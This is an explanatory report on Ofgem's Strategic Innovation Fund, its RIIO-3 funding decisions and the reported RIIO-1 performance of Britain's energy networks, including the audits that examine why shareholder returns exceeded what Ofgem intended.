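| Discovery | Feasibility study | Up to 5 months | Up to £200,000 |
| Alpha | Testing possible solutions and detailed design | Up to 8 months | Up to £650,000 |
| Beta | Building and demonstrating the preferred solution | 9 months to 5 years | From £650,000 |
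| Deployment (new in RIIO-3) | Putting a proven solution into ordinary use | Varies | From £500,000 |

Ofgem decides separately at each stage, and winning funding for one stage does not guarantee it for the next. An idea that proves unworkable in its feasibility study therefore costs customers no more than £200,000. A company that has already done the early work elsewhere can start at a later stage. Ofgem plans to hold three application rounds, called cycles, each year.

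**Who chooses the topics.** For RIIO-3, Ofgem set up an independent taskforce of industry experts to recommend a small number of long-term problems. Energy Systems Catapult reported that Ofgem and Innovate UK, the government innovation agency that runs the fund for Ofgem, had announced five: faster connections for businesses, faster building and maintenance, home energy devices that work immediately, an end to power cuts, and local balancing of supply and demand. A group of network companies, suppliers and outside innovators leads the work on each problem and publishes a plan for it. At least one senior person from a network company is accountable for each group's results.

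**Who can apply.** Only a licensed network company or the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the electricity system and plans the wider energy system, can lead an application. Both are expected to bring in partners such as start-ups, universities and equipment makers. A Discovery application must meet eleven criteria, including addressing one of the chosen problems, offering a potential net benefit to consumers or the wider energy system, giving value for money, building on earlier work and having a plan for sharing the lessons learned. Alpha and Beta projects must also show how the innovation could spread.

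One criterion is that a project must be new or risky enough that the company would not do it as ordinary business or pay for it from another part of the price control. This is a test of additionality, meaning whether the work would have happened without the funding. It is hard to apply because Ofgem cannot observe what the company would have done without the money, and the company, which has the best idea, has an incentive to say it would not have done the project.

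**Who judges.** Innovate UK first checks that an application fits the chosen problem. Independent experts then score it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and can recommend it only if it scores at least 3 on all of them. NESO gives a view on whether NESO itself should be involved. Ofgem makes the final decision, usually within twelve weeks, and can change a project or fund only part of it. A rejected applicant can ask for feedback but cannot formally dispute the decision. If the company then wants to pay for the same project out of its Network Innovation Allowance, it has to tell Ofgem first.

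Electricity customers pay for projects led by electricity companies, and gas customers pay for projects led by gas companies. A gas project can also help electricity users, but it has to offer gas customers a net benefit. NESO and the owner of the gas transmission system collect the money through their charges and pass it to the winners. Customers also cover Innovate UK's costs.

The company and its partners normally contribute 10% of a project's cost. The company's share has to be its own money, while partners can contribute staff time or other services. Ofgem can reduce the contribution to 5% or nothing for a risky project whose benefits would go mostly to consumers or beyond the networks. It can ask for more when the technology is well established and the company or a partner stands to profit.

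**Who owns the results.** Each participant keeps the intellectual property it brought and owns what it creates during the project. Other network companies can use the new intellectual property they need to copy the project on their own networks without paying royalties, but they have to buy any commercial products based on technology that a partner already owned. Everyone else has to negotiate a licence to use the new intellectual property.

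When a network company earns royalties, it shares them with customers according to who paid for the project:

company's share = company's contribution ÷ (customers' funding + company's contribution)

If customers paid £900,000 and the company paid £100,000, and royalties come to £200,000 after the cost of managing the rights, the company keeps £20,000 and customers get £180,000. The formula does not apply to a partner's royalties. Instead, Ofgem expects a partner that could profit from a project to pay a fair share of its costs from the start.

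Ofgem presumes that project data is open unless the company can justify withholding it. At the end of every stage, the company must write a report and present its findings at a public event, including what did not work. It can leave out details that would harm a partner commercially, as long as other networks can still learn enough to repeat the success or avoid the failure.

### One project from application to close-down

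Northern Powergrid, which distributes electricity in Yorkshire and north-east England, applied for Discovery funding in June 2026. Its project, BFIIT (Bradford Flexible Industrial Infrastructure Transition), would develop a way to plan several kinds of energy supply for industry together, using real sites around Bradford. Ofgem's *Strategic Innovation Fund (SIF) Cycle 6 Project Applications* (2026) gives the budget as £226,827. Northern Powergrid and its partners offered £28,590, or 12.6%, and asked the fund for the other £198,237, just under the limit.

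The experts gave BFIIT an average of 4 on six criteria and 3, the minimum, on the other five. They liked its partners, its project plan and its approach to sharing results, but were less sure about the benefits. One expert thought the method looked labour-intensive and might not save money when repeated elsewhere. One also thought the project failed the tests for novelty and for network innovation, because the partners could do the work as ordinary business, but the majority disagreed and recommended funding.

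Ofgem approved the project on 25 August 2026 with two conditions. Before the kick-off meeting, Northern Powergrid had to supply its subcontractors' rates, which the experts could not see clearly. At the meeting, the company had to explain in detail how its network business would be involved. The applicants had asked NESO in their application to join as a partner, but NESO declined because it lacked the capacity.

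These conditions address the experts' doubts by requiring more paperwork after the award. That is probably sensible for a study costing customers less than £200,000. But the dissenting expert had asked whether customers should be paying at all, and a breakdown of who will handle what does not answer that question.

Under the governance rules, Northern Powergrid must hold the kick-off meeting within a month of the project's start, sign contracts with all its partners within three months of the award, and submit its report within a month of finishing. It could then apply for Alpha funding and later for Beta. The experts wanted better information on subcontractors' rates in the Alpha application.

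Supervision is much heavier at Beta. The company meets its monitoring officer every three months and publishes an annual report. At one or more "stage gates", Ofgem and Innovate UK check the project's performance and whether there is still a good reason for doing it. To close the project, the company has three months to submit:

- a final report
- an independent accountant's report on the spending
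- an updated cost-benefit analysis
- an updated plan for putting the solution into use

Ofgem can stop a project that is performing badly or that events have made pointless, for example because the government has chosen a different technology. If a company is at fault for not delivering something it promised, Ofgem can take back the money assigned to that deliverable. A company that abandons a project without permission must return all the money it received for the project. Money left over at the end goes back to customers.

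Ofgem's current rules provide no bonus for good delivery, unlike those of the Low Carbon Networks Fund. A company that runs a project well keeps its funding and might later earn royalties, or a share of the savings if the idea cuts its costs. Apart from these rewards, Ofgem relies on taking money back, which requires it to show that the company was at fault.

### What Ofgem decided for RIIO-3

In its final decisions for RIIO-3, Ofgem put about £500m into the Strategic Innovation Fund and £258.5m into allowances. It can increase the fund if necessary. Together, the two amounts equal about 2.6% of the £28.7bn of network spending that Ofgem initially approved. The comparison is only rough, because electricity distributors and NESO can also win money from the fund.

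Companies asked for £328.6m in allowances. Ofgem assessed each request separately and granted an allowance only where the company had shown that it needed the money and could deliver the projects.

| Company | Sector | Requested (£m) | Draft decision (£m) | Final decision (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Grid Electricity Transmission | Electricity | 135.0 | 117.5 | 117.5 |
| Scottish Hydro Electric Transmission | Electricity | 25.5 | 20.0 | 24.0 |
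| SP Transmission | Electricity | 22.5 | 20.7 | 22.5 |
| National Gas | Gas | 40.0 | 11.2 | 21.5 |
| SGN | Gas | 30.7 | 6.2 | 24.3 |
| Wales & West Utilities | Gas | 37.9 | 12.2 | 18.5 |
| Cadent | Gas | 21.5 | 18.0 | 18.4 |
| Northern Gas Networks | Gas | 15.5 | 9.7 | 11.9 |

The electricity companies got 90% of what they asked for and the gas companies 65%. SGN's allowance nearly quadrupled between the draft and final decisions after it supplied more evidence. Either SGN made a very poor case at first or Ofgem judged it very poorly, and we can't tell which from the totals alone.

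A company can spend its allowance on projects that could help the energy transition or customers in vulnerable situations, if it would otherwise have no incentive to do them. It has much more freedom than under the Strategic Innovation Fund, which Ofgem reserves for larger, riskier or more complicated work. As a guide, projects that need a demonstration costing £3m to £5m or more belong in the fund. But Ofgem decided to watch the allowances more closely and challenge companies that report badly. Its governance rules now come with examples of good reports, according to its *RIIO-3 NIA Governance Document* (2026).

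Companies can no longer use the allowance for work on hydrogen heating, blending hydrogen into the gas supply, or capturing and storing carbon. They can still use it for work on biomethane and decommissioning the gas network. Eight respondents objected that the exclusion would delay evidence needed for net zero and that other funding did not suit early research. National Gas argued that reusing its pipes would benefit customers by reducing the risk of their paying for assets nobody needed. Five respondents from outside the network companies supported the exclusion, saying hydrogen's future was too uncertain for customers to fund this work.

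Ofgem agreed with the five. It pointed out that customers had already paid for a lot of this research in RIIO-2, and said it would reconsider if government policy changed. The case for the exclusion is fairly strong. If hydrogen heating never arrives, gas customers will have paid for research that would mainly have benefited the gas networks. But the exclusion may leave the government with less evidence when it decides.

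**Deployment.** Ofgem set aside £50m of the £500m to put proven innovations into use. The money can cover the whole cost, and the innovation need not have come from one of Ofgem's own funds. A company that installs a cheaper technology already keeps part of the saving, but some innovations mainly help other companies or consumers, and others cost more than the company's share of the savings. Applicants therefore face the additionality test again, at a stage when the technology works and they have the least excuse for not paying themselves. They have to say what they would gain under the price control's other incentives, and why they would not go ahead without the money.

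**Outsiders.** A technology firm still needs a network company to apply for innovation funding on its behalf, ten years after Ofgem first talked about letting outsiders bid directly. This is a particular problem for ideas that would benefit consumers but not the networks. For RIIO-3, Ofgem decided to publish a list of areas where such ideas are needed and let outsiders send it proposals. It will introduce them to network companies and help look for funding.

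Most of the 22 respondents supported this, but some worried that it would create extra work if unsuccessful innovators used it to challenge rejections. Ofgem kept the process within the existing fund and said that no company would have to take up a proposal. A network can therefore still turn down an idea that doesn't benefit it, which was the original difficulty. However, companies must record their early dealings with innovators, and Ofgem can ask to see the record and follow up rejected ideas.

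### The 2026 awards

Ofgem announced two rounds of awards in the first half of 2026. The figures come from UKRI's *£36.7 million to deliver net zero energy networks for consumers* and UKRI's *Ofgem SIF*. (UKRI is Innovate UK's parent body.)

| Stage | Cycle 4, February 2026 | Cycle 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 13 projects, £1.8m | 8 projects, £1.0m |
| Alpha | 7 projects, £3.3m | 7 projects, £3.2m |
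| Beta | 5 projects, £31.6m | 3 projects, £18.7m |
| Total | 25 projects, £36.7m | 18 projects, £22.9m |

The eight Beta projects took 84% of the money, at an average of about £6.3m each. The 21 feasibility studies took less than 5%.

Renewable Energy Magazine's *Ofgem SIF awards £22.9 million to support UK energy projects* (2026) describes some of the Cycle 5 winners. Northern Powergrid is leading a Beta project to build a computer model of several energy networks that updates in near real time, to help their control rooms coordinate. NESO is leading another Beta project on the security risks that quantum computing poses to energy equipment. At the Alpha stage, National Grid will test robots that plant seagrass, because offshore cables are spreading and marine habitats need restoring. Southern Gas won Discovery money to study making synthetic methane and storing energy between seasons, so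 the gas networks can still charge customers for some research into their future.

Cycle 6 was the first to include the five new problems. Innovate UK Business Connect's *Ofgem Strategic Innovation Fund Discovery Cycle 6* advertised up to £30m for Discovery projects. Ofgem received eleven applications, which at £200,000 each could have used at most £2.2m. Five came from the groups in charge of the new problems, to pay for writing their plans. Ofgem redacts unsuccessful projects from its published decisions, and it redacted only one of the eleven, so the other ten appear to have won funding. At this stage, at least, applicants had to reach the minimum score but hardly had to compete with one another.

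## The reported record: what RIIO-1 companies delivered and earned

The companies met most of their output targets under RIIO-1, whose last price control ended in March 2023. In three of the four sectors, they also spent less than Ofgem had allowed, and their shareholders earned between 8.3% and 13.1% a year above inflation. In the fourth sector, gas transmission, the only company overspent and its shareholders earned 6.6%.

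### Results by sector

The figures below for gas and for electricity transmission cover the eight years to March 2021 and come from Ofgem's *RIIO-GD1 Annual Performance Report 2020/21* (2022), *Gas Transmission Network Performance Summary 2020-21* (2022) and *RIIO-ET1 Performance Summary 2020-21*. The electricity distribution figures run to March 2023 and come from Ofgem's *RIIO-1 Electricity Distribution Summary Annual Report* (2025). That report doesn't include returns, so the range of returns in the table comes from Ofgem's *RIIO-ED1 Network Performance Summary 2021-22* (2023), which uses a forecast for the final year.

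| Sector | Main results | Targets missed in the final year | Totex against allowance | Return on regulatory equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transmission (3 companies) | 99.997% reliability; all beat their targets for lost supply | One company, for leaks of an insulating gas | £15.5bn against £19.3bn (−20%) | 9.4% to 11.3% |
| Gas transmission (1 company) | No problems with safety, customer satisfaction or connections | Minor problems in two of five output categories | £3.2bn against £3.0bn (+8%) | 6.6% |
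| Gas distribution (8 networks) | All beat their targets for cutting the risk from iron pipes; reached over 99% of gas escapes on time, against a target of 97% | Four networks, for connections; one, for the length of interruptions | £17.4bn against £19.5bn (−10.7%) | 8.5% to 13.1% |
| Electricity distribution (14 networks) | 19% fewer power cuts; customer satisfaction up from 8.0 to 9.1 out of 10; 109% of the target for lower asset risk | Eight networks, for planned power cuts; five of the six company groups, for speed of connections | £34.7bn against £35.8bn (−2.8%) | 8.3% to 11.2% |

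Some outputs were meant to vary with demand. National Grid's transmission business connected 12 gigawatts of new power stations and wind farms, compared with 33.7 in its original plan, and installed 36 large transformers instead of 72, because fewer customers needed them. Ofgem's uncertainty mechanisms cut the company's allowance to match, and the 20% underspend in the table is measured against that reduced allowance.

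### What a missed target cost

Scottish Hydro Electric Transmission, which owns the transmission network in the north of Scotland, had a yearly limit on leaks of sulphur hexafluoride, an extremely potent greenhouse gas used to insulate high-voltage equipment. In 2020-21 the company exceeded its limit by 85kg, or 22%, the fifth time in eight years it had done so. It attributed this to having much more equipment containing the gas. The company was penalised for the excess, but Ofgem put its net loss from the leakage scheme at only £0.44m over the eight years, during which it earned about £25m from its other output incentives.

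In London, the gas distributor Cadent left customers without gas for longer than its target allowed. Ofgem attributed this mainly to the difficulty of restoring supply in blocks of flats and to the pandemic. Cadent had already paid £24m for past failures involving flats, set up a £20m community fund and begun an improvement plan in 2019. The median interruption in these buildings then fell from 20.9 days in 2018-19 to 13 days in 2020-21. Cadent had to make up for the missed target during RIIO-2 without any extra allowance.

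In other cases, missing a target cost companies nothing. Ofgem raised the gas distributors' target for connecting fuel-poor households from 77,450 to 91,203, but later decided not to penalise any distributor that missed the higher target. Eight electricity distribution networks missed their targets for planned power cuts in 2022-23, but the sector still earned £155.7m that year from the power cut scheme. Planned cuts carry less weight in the scheme, and only one company group missed its targets for unplanned cuts.

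Rewards far exceeded penalties overall. Over the eight years, gas distributors earned about £609m from output incentives, and the electricity transmission companies earned about £180m.

### Where the companies underspent

National Grid's transmission business accounts for £3.3bn of the £3.8bn underspend in its sector, though later adjustments reported by the company would reduce its share to £2.8bn. It spent 40% less than its allowance on work such as replacing and refurbishing existing equipment. The company told Ofgem that its transformers were deteriorating more slowly than it had predicted, that it could keep equipment in service for longer, and that it had found cheaper ways to replace it.

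Customers gain when a company finds that a transformer will last another ten years. But the company had helped justify its allowance by predicting that the transformer would wear out sooner, so it also profits from having been too pessimistic. Customers get about £2bn of the sector's underspend, and the companies keep about £1.8bn.

The gas distributors saved £1.3bn on replacing iron pipes, nearly two-thirds of their total underspend. Ofgem had funded them to replace a certain amount of pipe but judged them mainly on how much risk they removed. By choosing riskier pipes, the companies beat the risk target without doing all the work in their allowance. Output targets are meant to encourage this kind of saving, but the Health and Safety Executive still requires the companies to replace a set amount of pipe by 2030, so they may only have postponed some of the work.

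Electricity distributors underspent by £1.0bn on reinforcing their networks, partly because people bought electric cars and heat pumps more slowly than expected. They also spent £1.8bn less than planned on replacing and refurbishing equipment, and £0.9bn more than planned on dealing with faults. The companies attributed the extra spending on faults to extreme weather and the cost of contractors during the pandemic, and the sector exceeded its target for reducing asset risk, so neglect of the networks is not the most likely explanation, although it would produce the same spending pattern. Ofgem lists the companies' reasons for each underspend without estimating how much each reason saved.

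The distributors also underspent their Network Innovation Allowances, using £209m of the £281m and forfeiting the rest.

### What shareholders earned

Ofgem designed RIIO-1 so that a gas distributor could earn a return in the low double digits if it did well, and no more than the cost of debt if it did badly. The sector averaged 11.2%, and no network came close to the bottom of that range.

The results of the six electricity distribution company groups can be compared. The operational return leaves out the effects of borrowing costs and tax.

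| Company group | Totex against allowance, 2015 to 2023 | Operational return | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Power Networks | −10.2% | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Electricity North West | −8.2% | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| National Grid Electricity Distribution (formerly Western Power Distribution) | −2.0% | 9.6% | 9.4% |
| Northern Powergrid | 0.0% | 7.6% | 9.2% |
| Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks | +2.7% | 6.2% | 8.3% |
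| SP Energy Networks | +3.2% | 6.1% | 10.0% |

The three groups that underspent had much higher operational returns than the others, much as RIIO's designers would have hoped. Total returns did not follow this pattern, as SP Energy Networks overspent the most and had the lowest operational return but the second-highest total return.

Inflation has a lot to do with this. A network's regulatory asset value rises with retail prices, while most of its debt stays fixed in pounds, so high inflation benefits shareholders at the expense of lenders. National Grid Electricity Distribution's *Regulatory Financial Performance Reporting 2022-23* (2023) puts the company's return at 21.0% for 2022-23, when inflation reached 12.9%, and 9.8 percentage points of that return came from debt. The company's eight-year return rose from a forecast 9.4% to 10.5%, mostly for the same reason. Electricity North West's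 *Regulatory Financial Performance Reporting (RFPR) Commentary* (2023) also gives 10.5%, and SP Energy Networks' *Regulatory Financial Performance Report 2022/23* (2023) gives 11.0%. All three are at least a percentage point above Ofgem's earlier figures for these companies, so the range of 8.3% to 11.2% is probably too low.

SP Energy Networks thinks the return on regulatory equity is a misleading measure. Over the eight years it paid £648m in net interest and received an allowance of £397m, so its shareholders had to cover the remaining £251m in cash. The gain from inflation reaches them only as customers pay off the asset value, which takes up to 45 years. The company would prefer to report operating profit as a share of the capital it employs. It is right that the return on regulatory equity shouldn't be read as cash profit. But leaving out the inflation gain would also be misleading,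 because the asset value has already gone up and customers will have to pay for it.

Reported returns also depend on the assumed level of debt. Electricity North West's return falls from 10.5% to 9.1% when calculated with its actual mix of debt and equity instead of the notional one.

### Who reports and who checks

All these figures come from company reports, which follow Ofgem's templates and instructions. Electricity distributors submit their financial results by 31 July each year. Ofgem then reviews the reports and decides in the autumn which storms and other exceptional events to exclude from the power cut figures. The company figures for 2022-23 above predate that review. Ofgem publishes its own view of financial performance, but *RIIO-1 Electricity Distribution*, its data file for the final year, states that this view is based on what the companies reported.

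Ofgem also summarises performance with traffic-light ratings. According to the National Audit Office, green generally means that a company met its target, amber that it missed by up to 5%, and red that it missed by more. The exact criteria differ between outputs.

Companies also helped set their targets. National Grid Electricity Distribution's *Business Plan Commitment Report* explains that Western Power Distribution's commitments came from that company's own 2013 business plan. Western Power Distribution's asset risk target came from its own planned replacement work. It achieved 114% of that target, which could mean that it managed its equipment well or that it had planned cautiously.

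Companies can also describe their own results more favourably than Ofgem does. Cadent's *Our performance in RIIO GD1* attributes the targets the company missed in 2020-21 solely to the pandemic and omits the difficulties in blocks of flats that Ofgem mentioned. Wales & West Utilities' *Strategic Performance Overview* reports that the company met all its commitments except connections for fuel-poor households, but Ofgem recorded that it also missed a standard for larger connections in the final year. Ofgem caught these small discrepancies. It is harder to detect that a target was too easy when a company reports its results accurately.

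### What the figures cannot show

Ofgem applied RIIO to every energy network in Britain, so no group of similar companies stayed on RPI-X for comparison. The National Audit Office noted that British customers have fewer and shorter power cuts than customers in most European countries, but those countries differ from Britain in many ways besides network regulation.

Comparing RIIO-1 with earlier years is not much better, because reliability was already improving. By 2020 power cuts were about 50% less frequent than in 2002, when Ofgem first rewarded companies for preventing them, an average fall of about 4% a year. The 19% fall over RIIO-1 was no more than 3% a year, so it is poor evidence that RIIO sped progress up. The lower rate doesn't prove that RIIO slowed progress either, since the two periods overlap and each further improvement is probably harder than the last.

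The choice of final year also affects the size of the reported improvement. A year earlier, Ofgem had reported that power cuts were down by 23% and their duration by 18%. With one more year of data, the falls were 19% and 12%.

Some of the targets also seem to have been easy to meet. In 2022-23 Electricity North West had 26.6 interruptions per 100 customers against a target of 45.6, and the National Audit Office found that companies were already beating their power cut targets before the price control began. National Grid Electricity Distribution's target for customer satisfaction was 8.2 out of 10, when the industry average before RIIO-1 was already 8.0. Satisfaction kept rising well past the target, so customers seem to have got a better service, whether or not RIIO was the reason.

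These figures don't show whether customers got good value. Ofgem has tried to measure this over time, without much success. One of its measures divides the cost of the networks by the country's generating capacity. This is easy to calculate, but it ignores the quality of service. It can also improve for reasons unrelated to the networks, because wind farms need more capacity than gas power stations to produce the same amount of electricity.

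Ofgem also commissioned researchers at the University of Cambridge to measure the networks' productivity since 1990. They found some evidence that productivity had grown when they counted better service as part of the networks' output. The size of the growth depends on how much customers value having fewer power cuts, which the researchers said needed more study. They also found major gaps in the official statistics on energy networks, which Ofgem cannot fill without help from the Office for National Statistics.

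## Audits and reviews: why returns were higher than intended

When Ofgem designed RIIO-1, it expected an electricity network company's shareholders to earn between about 2.5% and 10.5% a year above inflation, with only the best companies getting near the top of that range. By 2019 the nine companies were forecasting 9.2% on average, and three expected around 10%, according to the National Audit Office.

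The middle of Ofgem's range is 6.5%, which was also the average baseline return before any rewards or penalties. A company of average quality ought to finish somewhere near there, but the average company was heading for 2.7 percentage points more. The auditors split the total up, using the companies' own forecasts from April 2019:

| Source of return over RIIO-1 | Transmission | Distribution | All nine companies |
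|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline return | £3,390m (7.0%) | £4,200m (6.1%) | £7,590m (6.5%) |
| Spending less than allowed | £800m (1.6%) | £580m (0.9%) | £1,380m (1.2%) |
| Other performance rewards | £320m (0.7%) | £1,440m (2.1%) | £1,750m (1.5%) |
| Total | £4,510m (9.3%) | £6,220m (9.1%) | £10,720m (9.2%) |

These figures leave out gas and the effects of borrowing costs and tax. The distribution companies were only halfway through their price control, so half of that column was still an estimate. The two kinds of reward also overlap, because a company that spends more to prevent power cuts earns less for keeping costs down but more for reliability.

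The auditors concluded that returns were too high both because the 6.5% was generous and because the extra 2.7 points were easy to earn. They found that customers had received a good service but paid more for it than they should have.

### The baseline return

Nobody can observe the return that investors require, so regulators estimate it with a standard formula:

required return = risk-free rate + equity beta × (total market return − risk-free rate)

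The risk-free rate is the return on a very safe investment, such as a government bond. The total market return is the average return on shares. Equity beta measures how risky one company's shares are compared with the rest, where 1 is average. Network companies have customers who cannot leave, so their beta should be below 1.

Ofgem used a beta of 0.95 for electricity transmission and the equivalent of about 0.90 for electricity distribution. In 2010, one of its consultants had analysed market data and found that networks were substantially less risky than Ofgem had previously assumed. Ofgem doubted the analysis and chose a beta in line with earlier price controls, outside the range the analysis implied. In documents from the time, it argued that RIIO was no less risky for companies than the old method.

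The auditors thought other factors might have contributed. Regulators at the time generally preferred to set returns too high rather than too low, because a company that cannot raise money may let its network decay. Ofgem also expected a great deal of investment. It held private meetings with the transmission companies shortly before the decision, which each company could appeal.

To estimate what the decision cost customers, the auditors replaced Ofgem's betas with the 0.75 it was proposing for transmission in RIIO-2. They raised this to 0.84 for distribution, where Ofgem had assumed more debt, and changed no other numbers. With these betas, customers would have paid at least £800m less.

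A rough calculation shows how the choice of beta affected returns. With a risk-free rate of 2% and a market return of 7.25%, a beta of 0.95 gives the 7% baseline for transmission, while a beta of 0.75 gives 5.9%. The lower baseline would reduce the £3,390m in the table by about £500m, and the same calculation for distribution gives a reduction of about £200m. The total of about £700m is close to the auditors' figure, although their exact inputs will have differed.

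The £800m estimate relies partly on hindsight. Ofgem chose the 0.75 figure years later, partly on newer evidence, and the calculation assumes that companies would have invested just as much on a lower return. But Ofgem had the consultant's analysis before it made the original decision. It also changed course fairly soon. In 2014 the Competition Commission used a lower beta for a Northern Irish network, which helped persuade Ofgem to give electricity distributors a lower baseline than transmission companies.

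By 2019 Ofgem was assuming that companies listed on the London stock market return 5.25% to 5.75% above inflation on average. The RIIO-1 baseline return was higher, even though most investors consider energy networks safer than the average company.

### Where the extra returns came from

Ofgem had already hired the consultancy Cambridge Economic Policy Associates (CEPA) to find out why companies were earning so much. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO Framework and RIIO-1 Performance* (2018) compared what each company had spent and delivered with its allowances and targets, then looked closely at the largest gaps. It had four years of data for transmission and gas and two years for electricity distribution, and relied on company forecasts for the remaining years.

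CEPA used data that Ofgem had collected from the companies and did not verify it. Its remit excluded the baseline return and any comparison of the companies' unit costs. The review therefore covers only the extra returns, and it is weakest at showing which companies were really efficient.

A few items accounted for more than half of the extra returns in electricity distribution, gas distribution and electricity transmission. Cheaper inputs added to returns in transmission and gas distribution.

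| Cause | Who gained | Effect on annual return |
|---|---|---|
| Beating power cut targets | Electricity distributors | 1.6 points |
| Spending less on iron mains | Gas distributors | 1.9 points |
| National Grid spending less on existing equipment | Electricity transmission, averaged across the sector | 1.3 points |
| Input prices below forecast, first four years | National Grid's electricity transmission business | 0.8 points |
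| | Gas distributors | 0.7 points |
| | National Grid's gas transmission business | 0.4 points |

The rows overlap, since cheaper materials also made iron mains cheaper to replace.

A rule change made underspending worth more. Companies had previously received their share of a saving over five years, but under RIIO-1 they received it over the life of the assets, which can be 45 years. If the allowed return is higher than investors need, waiting for the money is profitable, so the generous allowed return increased the reward for underspending.

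### Power cut targets that companies had already met

Ofgem set the targets for unplanned power cuts using data up to 2012-13, but the price control did not start until April 2015. The companies kept improving in the meantime, and several were already beating their targets when it began. The National Audit Office attributed the problem partly to Ofgem's practice of telling companies their targets well in advance, which stops Ofgem from using the latest figures.

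Ofgem had tried to prevent this. Under the previous control, the targets had stayed largely flat, and companies had collected rewards as reliability gradually improved. Ofgem therefore made the RIIO-1 targets tighten every year. A company's target fell by 1.5% a year while it had more interruptions than the benchmark, and by 0.5% a year once it matched or beat the benchmark. But power cuts had been falling by about 4% a year since 2002, so the targets were unlikely to catch up.

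Suppose a company enters the control with 50 interruptions per 100 customers and a target of 60. If the target falls by 0.5% a year, it is still about 58 after eight years, so the company earns a reward every year without improving further.

Ofgem also raised the reward for each interruption avoided, to match the value it placed on lost supply in transmission. Over the first two years, the distributors earned around £185m a year from the scheme, 77% of the maximum, and two networks reached their caps. CEPA estimated that the scheme added a little over £3 to the average distribution charge.

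In its 2015 appeal, British Gas argued that Ofgem should have used data from 2013-14 to set the targets. The Competition and Markets Authority did not accept that the targets would systematically reward companies for not improving, and it left them in place. The law allows such appeals only on limited grounds, so the ruling did not establish that the targets were good. British Gas appears to have been right. Every network beat both of its targets in the first year, and all but one did in the second. The exception narrowly missed its target for the number of interruptions.

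Customers got fewer and shorter power cuts, and CEPA did not dispute that the scheme helped, but it objected that the rewards were out of proportion to the improvement. It also noted that Ofgem might fund new equipment through the totex allowance and then reward the company again for the power cuts the equipment prevented.

### Iron mains and a superseded safety policy

Old iron gas pipes can leak, and the Health and Safety Executive used to require distributors to remove a set length of them. Before RIIO-1 began, it gave distributors more freedom to deal with the riskiest pipes first and to manage some of the others through maintenance. Ofgem still based its allowances on the older, more expensive approach.

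After four years the distributors had replaced 2% less pipe than planned but had spent about 20% less, so each kilometre cost them roughly 18% less than Ofgem had assumed. Ofgem told CEPA that some of them had started with narrow pipes, which are cheaper to replace and can count as removing more risk in the model used to set the targets. Two distributors had already exceeded their risk-reduction targets for the full eight years.

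This was a reasonable response to the new policy, but it left the expensive pipes for later. If Ofgem then based the next allowance on the remaining work, customers would pay for the expensive pipes in full after the companies had profited from doing the cheap ones.

CEPA accepted that Ofgem might not have been able to justify a lower allowance so soon after the policy changed. But Ofgem could have arranged to review the allowance once the distributors had some experience. It did something similar for medium-sized pipes above a certain level of risk, where the allowance depended on how much work a company actually did.

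Distributors were also paid a second time for replacing old pipes, because new pipes leak less and distributors earned separate rewards for reducing gas leaks. CEPA could find no clear link between the leakage targets and the money Ofgem had provided for new pipes.

### Allowances for work that companies did not do

After four years, National Grid's electricity transmission business had spent £856m (35%) less than its allowance for replacing and refurbishing equipment. The largest underspends were on circuit breakers (£213m), protection and control systems (£192m) and underground cables (£188m).

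Ofgem had examined this allowance in detail, with help from consultants, but had not tied it to particular results. RIIO-1 had measures of asset risk, but Ofgem did not use them to set the allowance, each transmission company calculated them in its own way, and the rules for taking money back were vague. When National Grid spent a third less, Ofgem had no good way to tell whether the company had found a cheaper way to do the job or had done less of it.

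All three transmission companies changed their replacement plans after the control began, because they had learned more about their equipment's condition. CEPA suggested that Ofgem find out why they had not known this earlier. Inspection methods may simply have improved. But a company gains little by discovering that its equipment is in good shape until it has received its allowance, after which the discovery is very profitable.

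In Scotland the problem came from fast-tracking, in which Ofgem accepted the two transmission companies' plans early. Those plans included fixed allowances for projects needed only if new generators, particularly onshore wind farms, went ahead. Without the early settlement, Ofgem would have put these projects under an uncertainty mechanism. When developers delayed or cancelled their wind farms, the unspent allowances counted as an underspend, and the companies kept a share of it.

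One of SP Transmission's projects was meant to keep the voltage stable if the Hunterston B nuclear power station closed. The station stayed open longer than expected, so the company no longer needed to do the work as Ofgem had specified. Ofgem had allowed £15m for this output, and decided to treat it as delivered if the company managed voltage efficiently across its network.

### Cheaper materials and labour

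RIIO-1 revenues rose with retail prices, but engineers' wages and the price of pipes could rise faster or slower. Ofgem therefore added an allowance for costs that it expected to outpace retail prices. It based the allowance on independent short-term forecasts and historical averages. CEPA repeated the calculation using the actual price indices. Ofgem had expected the cost of iron mains work to rise 0.6% a year faster than retail prices, but CEPA found that it had risen 0.5% a year more slowly than retail prices.

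Ofgem used the same method for electricity distribution, whose control began two years later, and the effect on returns there was roughly zero. A method with a built-in bias should have gone wrong both times, so the most likely explanation is bad luck for customers. The estimates are based on price indices, not the companies' own bills, so a company could have gained more or less than the table suggests, depending on the prices it paid.

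### Efficiency, luck and error

Of the causes listed here, input prices come closest to pure luck. The shortfall in wind farms was also luck, although the companies profited from it only because Ofgem had fixed the funding in advance. The power cut targets were mostly an error. It is much harder to tell how much of the rest was due to good management.

CEPA thought greater efficiency explained a good deal of the high returns. It took as a sign of this that nearly all the companies were spending less than their allowances while service improved. But companies with overly generous allowances and easy targets would also underspend and hit their targets. A study of unit costs might have distinguished between these explanations, but it was outside CEPA's remit, and CEPA acknowledged that it could not confidently attribute the gains to one cause.

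The differences between companies are better evidence. UK Power Networks expected its three networks to gain between 2.9 and 3.4 points from underspending, while three other electricity distribution networks expected to lose money on their spending. If Ofgem had simply overestimated costs across the board, all of them should have gained, so UK Power Networks' own performance probably explains some of its gain. On iron mains and power cuts, almost every company gained, which suggests that Ofgem's numbers were too generous.

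The National Audit Office gave similar reasons for the underspending in electricity: lower inflation, fewer new connections than expected, and greater savings than anyone could have foreseen. Ofgem also told the auditors that companies had probably overstated their likely costs in some areas. Ofgem had not worked out by how much, and the auditors recommended that it try.

CEPA expected Ofgem's mistakes in setting targets to keep favouring the companies. A company knows its own costs better than Ofgem does, so it will object to a target that is too hard but has no reason to mention one that is too easy. Ofgem is also cautious, because an unsafe network is worse than an expensive one. The National Audit Office added that Ofgem must be able to defend a target on appeal, so it needs solid evidence, and the companies hold most of it.

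The same happened in the water industry. Citizens Advice's *Things can only get beta* quotes a former chief executive of Ofwat, the water regulator, as saying that errors over twenty years had been "consistently in favour of companies rather than customers".

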